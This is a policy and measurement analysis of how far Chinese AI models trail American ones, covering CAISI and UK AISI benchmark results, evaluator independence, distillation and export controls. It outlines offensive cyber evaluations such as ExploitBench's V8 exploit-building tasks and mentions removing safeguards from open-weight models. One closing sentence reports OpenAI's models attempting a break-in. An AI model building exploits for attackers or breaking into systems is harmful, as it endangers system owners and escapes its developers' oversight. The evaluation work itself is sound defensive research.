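| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Difference | Combined standard error |
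|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 (imputed) | 39.3 | +7.3 | at least 4.0 |
| PortBench | 43.8 | 41.7 | −2.1 | 7.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.6 | 75.3 | +1.7 | 3.4 |
| FrontierScience | 73.5 | 74.5 | +1.0 | 4.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90.4 | 91.4 | +1.0 | 2.9 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97.1 | 98.6 | +1.5 | 1.4 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96.4 | 95.5 | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| SMT 2025 | 95.7 | 97.8 | +2.1 | 1.6 |

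Chance could explain any of these differences. With the four domains weighted equally, GLM-5.2 averages 69.5 per cent and V4 Pro 67.3. Four-fifths of that lead comes from the cybersecurity test, where V4 Pro's score is an estimate.

Opus 4.6 averages 72.7 on the same eight tests, so GLM-5.2 is about two-fifths of the way from V4 Pro to Opus 4.6. In May, CAISI measured a gap of 199 points between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6. Two-fifths of that is about 80 points, or 1.6 months of American progress at 50 points a month. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out 53 days after V4 Pro, which is slightly longer than 1.6 months. On this estimate, the lag of Chinese models stayed at about eight and a half months.

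The estimate is rough because GLM-5.2's lead has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so its true ability on these tests could be anywhere from V4 Pro's level to Opus 4.6's. But the match with GPT-5.2 implies a larger gain than the shared scores do, because OpenAI released GPT-5.2 four months after GPT-5, and four months of steady progress would be about 200 points.

In the meantime, CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, and with it the domain of abstract reasoning, and had added ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The total fell from 16 benchmarks to 15. The July report doesn't explain why CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2.

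Removing ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests, makes Chinese models look closer to the newest American ones, but it probably doesn't shorten the lag in months. American models reached V4 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 only after GPT-5 came out, so V4 Pro was ahead of GPT-5. Removing the test would therefore tend to lower V4 Pro relative to GPT-5 and lengthen its lag. The effect on GLM-5.2 depends on how it would have scored, and CAISI published no result for it.

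The greater weight on cybersecurity is a more likely cause. Cybersecurity's share rose from 20 to 25 per cent if CAISI still weighted its domains equally, and GLM-5.2 trailed by less in cybersecurity than overall. The new test, ExploitBench, may also have raised GLM-5.2's score. GLM-5.2 was 7 points below Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, so ExploitBench or the older tests may have helped to bring the two level. V4 Pro has no ExploitBench score, so the two Chinese models cannot be compared on the test that may matter most here.

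The mathematics prompt that Z.ai supplied also matters, because GLM-5.2's contest scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. V4 Pro's July scores are the same as its May scores, so CAISI evidently hadn't rerun it with Z.ai's prompt. Without the prompt, GLM-5.2 would have scored below V4 Pro on all three contests and lost between half and all of its lead in the weighted average. Using the prompt was reasonable, since CAISI had also run V4 Pro with the instructions its developer recommended. The prompt asks for a clearly labelled final answer, so it may only have stopped the grading software from missing correct answers. CAISI could test this by giving V4 Pro the same prompt.

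Matching a model to a named American release also makes the lag change in jumps. If CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 still closest to GPT-5, the lag would have been more than ten months. A score between GPT-5's and GPT-5.2's can therefore give a lag of either six months or ten, depending on which model is nearer.

Some of the narrowing of the lag from eight months to six may be real, especially in cybersecurity, but results on the shared tests suggest that most of it came from changes in the suite and from the way CAISI matches models. CAISI charts the July capability scores but doesn't give the numbers. If it listed V4 Pro's score beside those of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, readers could work out V4 Pro's lag on the new suite and see how much the change of suite alone had affected the result.

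### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and UK AISI reported on it jointly on 23 July. Because of how the model was hosted, they could run only a few tests, all in cybersecurity, and they called the results preliminary.

ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones the model reaches, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker chooses.

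The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against an average of 76 for the leading American models. Those American models ran arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. The two institutes found a similar order on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that UK AISI had also used to test V4 Pro. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best two American models did so six and seven times.

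ExploitBench scores also changed between reports. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent, with a standard error of 0.9, and six days later UK AISI and CAISI gave it 24 per cent. They didn't explain the difference, which is about a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2, so Kimi K3 is probably ahead but the size of its lead is uncertain. The highest score in the earlier report was 57 per cent, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so the American average of 76 per cent in the later one must reflect stronger models, a changed set-up or both.

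These results are not enough to estimate Kimi K3's overall lag. ExploitBench tests one kind of hacking on one piece of software, and cybersecurity is only one of the four domains in CAISI's July suite. A model's position in cybersecurity can differ a lot from its position in other domains, as the results for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 show. For an overall estimate, CAISI would also have needed to run Kimi K3 on its software, science and mathematics tests.

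Outside estimates of Kimi K3's overall lag range from about three to six months. Raschka calculated a lag of 95 days. thezvi estimated at least four months, with six as the best guess, and expected the model to do better on benchmarks than in practice. Kimi K3's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the Chinese trend line, which suggests steady progress rather than a sudden catch-up.

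### The record since August

CAISI appears to have published no evaluation of a Chinese model since the Kimi K3 report, which NIST last updated on 12 August. Under its new name, CAISSI, it has worked on other kinds of test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale AI developed DualChem with CAISSI and ran about 30 frontier models on it. The benchmark measures how much help models give and where their safeguards fall short, so it adds nothing to the estimates of the lag.

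Chinese developers have since replaced most of the models CAISI measured. DeepSeek followed the April preview with V4 Pro 0813 in August and V4.1 Flash in September, and CAISI's eight-month figure covers neither.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. It published the model's scores on ExploitBench and another hacking test, though it had reported no cybersecurity results for GLM-5.2. It released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with outside security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A developer that advertises its score on a public test has a reason to train for it, so ExploitBench may become less useful to CAISI.

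The most recent estimate of the lag is Raschka's, from 3 December. It uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time, unlike the company's better-known Intelligence Index. Raschka takes the day a model's weights became public and looks back to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Lag when the weights came out |
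|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, when it was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December its lag had grown to 93 days only because 29 days had passed. That is much shorter than the eight-month lag CAISI reported for V4 Pro. By this measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of the best American open-weight model.

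Part of the difference from CAISI's figure comes from the method. Raschka puts R1's lag at 130 days, or a little over four months, while a rough reading of CAISI's trend lines gives about six and a half months. If the same difference of about two months applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro, its lag at release would be a little over four months on CAISI's scale, about half of V4 Pro's. This is a guess based on a single model, and CAISI's tests may disadvantage recent Chinese models more than they did R1.

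*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) is more pessimistic about China's position. The article cites an Epoch AI estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag for GLM-5.3. The nine months in its full headline is an estimate of how far Chinese models could fall behind under certain conditions, not a measurement of their lag in November.

A model can also look more impressive in its first week than it does later. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis in July, but The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

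### Forecasts made from the lag

CAISI's measurements suggest two possible dates for a Chinese model to match GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, though CAISI published neither forecast. If Chinese models repeat American progress at the same speed, the lag will stay at eight months and one will reach GPT-5.5's level in late December. If they continue at their own slower pace of 43 points a month on CAISI's capability scale, they will need almost eleven months to cover the 460 points between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, which means mid-March 2027.

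On Raschka's index, Kimi K3 seems to have already caught up with GPT-5.5. If Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July as planned, a lag of 95 days leads back to 23 April, the day GPT-5.5 came out. Kimi K3's third place in July also supports this, because the only two models above it, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were both newer than GPT-5.5. CAISI's evidence is narrower and less favourable. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, below the 41 per cent that CAISI had reported for GPT-5.5, though figures from the two reports may not be fully comparable, because GLM-5.2's score changed between them.

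Forecasts that the lag will soon disappear have a weaker basis. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* quotes Srinivas Padmanabhuni, an Indian technology executive, as saying that what took ten months now takes four and that "soon there won't be a gap at all". UK AISI put the lag at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months for newer models. Padmanabhuni's numbers match the top of the first range and the bottom of the second, but the top fell only from ten months to seven, and the bottom from six to four.

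CAISI has published no overall score for any Chinese model newer than GLM-5.2, so it is still unknown whether a Chinese model has reached GPT-5.5's level across CAISI's suite.

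## CAISI's independence and the conclusions drawn for policy

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business and also administers the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. A report that Chinese models trail American ones suits both roles, so readers can fairly ask whether the government's interests affected the eight-month figure. People have also based arguments about export controls and sanctions on this and similar estimates, and the answer matters for those arguments too.

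### What the government asked for

Lutnick's June 2025 statement gave CAISI both measurement and advocacy work. The U.S. Department of Commerce told it to assess the adoption of foreign AI systems and "the state of international AI competition", and to look for backdoors in adversaries' models. It also told CAISI to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". CAISI was to work regularly with other Commerce bureaus, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.

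The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which appears in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gave CAISI the more specific job of studying Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publishing the results "as appropriate". The plan also called for assessments of American and adversary capabilities. It assumed an American lead, and described the risks in American models as a likely preview of what adversaries would soon have.

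NIST reported that CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for Chinese Communist Party talking points in four languages in 2025. CAISI did not repeat the test on V4 Pro. An agency looking for material against DeepSeek probably would have, though CAISI may have had too little time.

NIST's September 2025 announcement of CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation was much more openly political. It quoted Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The May 2026 page quotes no politician and doesn't advise anyone against using V4 Pro.

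### The charge of a political agenda

The Decoder wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". The only evidence it gave was that the gap looked steadier on Artificial Analysis' index than on CAISI's chart. Two indexes built from different tests can easily show different trends without either being biased.

DeepSeek and the Chinese government appear not to have replied publicly to the May report. The closest official response came after Kimi K3's release in July, when American officials were threatening sanctions over how Chinese companies trained their models. China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of politicising technology trade and of "hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere", according to the translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026). The ministry didn't mention CAISI or dispute any test result.

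CAISI's record since then gives some reason to trust it. It published findings favourable to DeepSeek on rank and cost, along with its table of scores and the intervals for overall capability. In July it worked with UK AISI on Kimi K3, and having a foreign partner makes it harder to slant a result unnoticed. That study covered only hacking and didn't include V4 Pro, so it provides little evidence about the May report.

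The better evidence comes from Epoch AI, which is outside government. Its index also puts V4 Pro level with GPT-5, a result that a political motive at CAISI can't explain.

A motive could still have affected the choice of tests, the weights, the token budgets and what went into the charts. CAISI says it fixed the suite in advance, but it could still have chosen tests on which Chinese models were likely to do badly. It had known since September 2025 that DeepSeek trailed most in software engineering and cybersecurity, and it later added hard tests of both. But a unit responsible for national security has good reasons to test hacking anyway, so the choice isn't evidence of bias.

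Outsiders can rerun the public tests and recalculate the weighted averages and costs, but they can't check the list of hacking challenges, the date CAISI finalized the suite, or PortBench.

It isn't clear which result a political motive would favour. A long lag makes current policy look successful, while a short one helps people who want stricter export controls and can also help AI companies. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* mentions a columnist's view that Chinese progress could be a "gift" to American AI firms because it strengthens their case against regulation.

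### Who decides what CAISI publishes

The White House's control over CAISI became more visible after the V4 Pro report. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times, reports that in June officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. It also reports that White House officials had made CAISI take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

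Politics had already affected who ran CAISI. The White House removed Collin Burns as director in April after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the renamed unit had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

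Apart from Burns's removal, these events came after the V4 Pro report, and none of them shows that anyone interfered with its results. But they raise doubts about which results reach the public. Testing continued in private, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The two assessments that CAISI published in July, after the order to stop, both concerned Chinese models and found them behind. If officials released only results they liked, the published numbers could all be correct and still give a misleading overall picture. There's no evidence that officials did this, but outsiders can't rule it out.

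Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the administration at the end of June to let CAISI resume publishing. His *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites the V4 Pro evaluation as one reason to keep a public evaluator, regardless of one's view of export controls.

### What three policy experts concluded from V4

Three fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, assessed V4 soon after its release. CFR dates their article to 29 April, two days before CAISI's report, so they couldn't have used the eight-month figure. They relied on DeepSeek's own paper and on earlier estimates that put the American lead at about seven months.

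In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (McGuire, Horowitz and Brandt, 2026), Chris McGuire argued that the US lead was holding and that export controls were working. His case rests on DeepSeek's dependence on American technology. US officials had said that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled NVIDIA Blackwell chips, which China may not legally buy. DeepSeek's V4 paper doesn't name the training chips, although its V3 paper did. DeepSeek had also admitted that it lacked the chips to serve V4 Pro to most customers. McGuire thought that closing the remaining loopholes could extend the lead from months to years.

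McGuire called DeepSeek's estimate of 3 to 6 months "broadly consistent" with a seven-month lead, but seven months is outside that range. CAISI's report, which found an eight-month lag, would have supported his argument better.

Michael Horowitz also thought America was ahead but considered adoption, which the eight-month lag doesn't measure, more important than the size of the lead. A cheap model that anyone can download may spread widely even if it is second best, especially in poorer countries. Horowitz put V4's price at a quarter or less of its American competitors', a much larger advantage than CAISI found over GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI's 2025 study gives some support to his point about adoption, as it found that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000 per cent since that January.

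Jessica Brandt saw V4 as an incremental advance and focused on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Brandt suggested sanctioning companies that do this without permission, adding them to the Commerce Department's trade restriction list, and persuading allies to treat the practice as industrial espionage.

### Why a lag doesn't reveal its cause

McGuire's conclusion requires a comparison with a world without export controls, which a lag alone can't provide. The United States first imposed broad controls on advanced AI chips for China in October 2022, and Epoch AI's measurements of the lag begin in 2023. There is no good series of earlier lags to compare them with.

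The smuggling allegation also supports two conclusions. If DeepSeek obtained banned chips, it evidently needed them, and the controls probably made them more expensive and harder to get. But if it got enough to train V4, the controls failed to keep them out. DeepSeek's shortage of chips for serving customers is better evidence that chips were scarce, though it doesn't necessarily mean DeepSeek lacked chips for training. The evidence for the serving shortage is mixed. DeepSeek's permanent price cut in May was odd for a company short of capacity, but its higher peak-hour prices in August suggest a shortage.

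Distillation could produce a steady lag even without a chip shortage. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026), McGuire explains that distillation takes hundreds of thousands or millions of queries and replaces only part of the training process. American companies also distill their own large models to make smaller ones.

A Chinese developer that needed six months to collect answers from a new American model, train on them and test the result would trail by about six months, however many chips it had. A developer that copied nothing but lost six months to a chip shortage would have the same lag. Ryan Fedasiuk, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *Down with American data centers! Up with Chinese AI!*, describes something close to the first case, an equilibrium in which Chinese laboratories distil and replicate leading models within months and then publish the weights.

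A model's strengths and weaknesses might hint at how it was trained. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 did well in general but badly at hacking because Moonshot had trained it on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers to them would be missing from the training data.

This doesn't explain V4 Pro's results nearly as well. V4 Pro was almost as far behind GPT-5.5 at porting programs and solving visual puzzles as at hacking, and hacking filters shouldn't block those tasks. GPT-5.4 mini was also weak at hacking and porting, even though OpenAI doesn't need to get around its own filters.

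China's Commerce Ministry rejects the distillation charge and says many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It cites the very short interval between American and Chinese releases but doesn't develop the argument. The timing gives the ministry some support in the case of Kimi K3, which came out less than seven weeks after Anthropic's Fable 5, the model that the White House's science adviser accused Moonshot of copying. That left little time to collect data and train on it, although Moonshot could still have used Fable 5's answers in a late stage of training. The argument doesn't address distillation from older models.

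Release dates can also affect the measured lag. DeepSeek optimised V4 to run on Huawei's chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction. Any delay from that work would have lengthened the lag without making the model worse. American companies can shorten the measured lag by holding back their best models, which also stops outsiders from distilling them.

Better evidence would come from cases where one cause changes and the others don't. If American companies blocked large-scale distillation and Chinese models then fell further behind with no change in their chip supply, distillation would look important. If a tighter chip rule had the same effect while access to American models stayed constant, McGuire's argument would be much stronger.

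### From eight months to "erased"

Kimi K3 arrived on 16 July, eleven weeks after CAISI's report. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* compared the new model with the eight-month estimate for DeepSeek and suggested that America's lead "may have collapsed". It based this on users' votes on Arena, where Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that people see). Kimi K3 also ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the general text ranking.

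That supports a lag of weeks on Arena, which is remarkably short but not zero. Comparing that lag with CAISI's figure also means comparing different models on different measures. Chinese models were only about five months behind on Arena in March, so some of the apparent narrowing comes from switching from test scores to votes.

A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published Kimi K3's much weaker hacking results. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, wrote that the results challenged Washington's anxiety about Chinese models. Hacking is as narrow a basis for judging the whole lead as front-end coding. McGuire cited the joint study as putting Kimi K3 about six months behind in cybersecurity, but the study's text gives no lag in months, so McGuire may have estimated the figure from its chart.

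In April, McGuire thought the gap might be widening. McGuire later concluded that China was "not falling further behind" and was staying 6 to 8 months back, but still recommended cutting it off from American computing power. These positions are compatible, because leaky controls could both slow China down and let it keep up. But if the same policy follows whether the gap is widening or steady, the case for it must rest on something other than the size of the lag.

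The administration turned its attention to distillation. Thorbecke reports in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and trade-list designations were "on the table". Both were among the measures Brandt had proposed in April. McGuire wanted to go further and stop American businesses and cloud providers from dealing in Chinese models. According to China's Commerce Ministry, nearly 200 American startups had urged the government not to cut off their access.

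### Time for defenders

Whatever its cause, the lag is useful to people who protect computer systems. UK AISI describes it as preparation time. When a closed model becomes able to find and exploit a new class of flaw, its developer can monitor users, block accounts or withdraw the model. Defenders with access can meanwhile use the model to find and fix the same flaws. Once an open-weight model reaches that level, anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and run it unobserved, and its developer can't recall the copies.

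The relevant lag here is UK AISI's estimate for hacking, four to seven months for recent open-weight models, rather than CAISI's eight months for overall capability. UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would catch up between August and November, while a defender who planned around eight months would have expected to have until December. UK AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat jumps of that size, so these dates are useful for planning but aren't forecasts.

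Defenders can also have less time than the full lag. If the lag is four to seven months, a defender who gets access to a closed model two months after its release has only two to five months left, and still has to install the fixes. Open-weight models can help defenders. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used them to fend off a break-in attempt by OpenAI's models in July.
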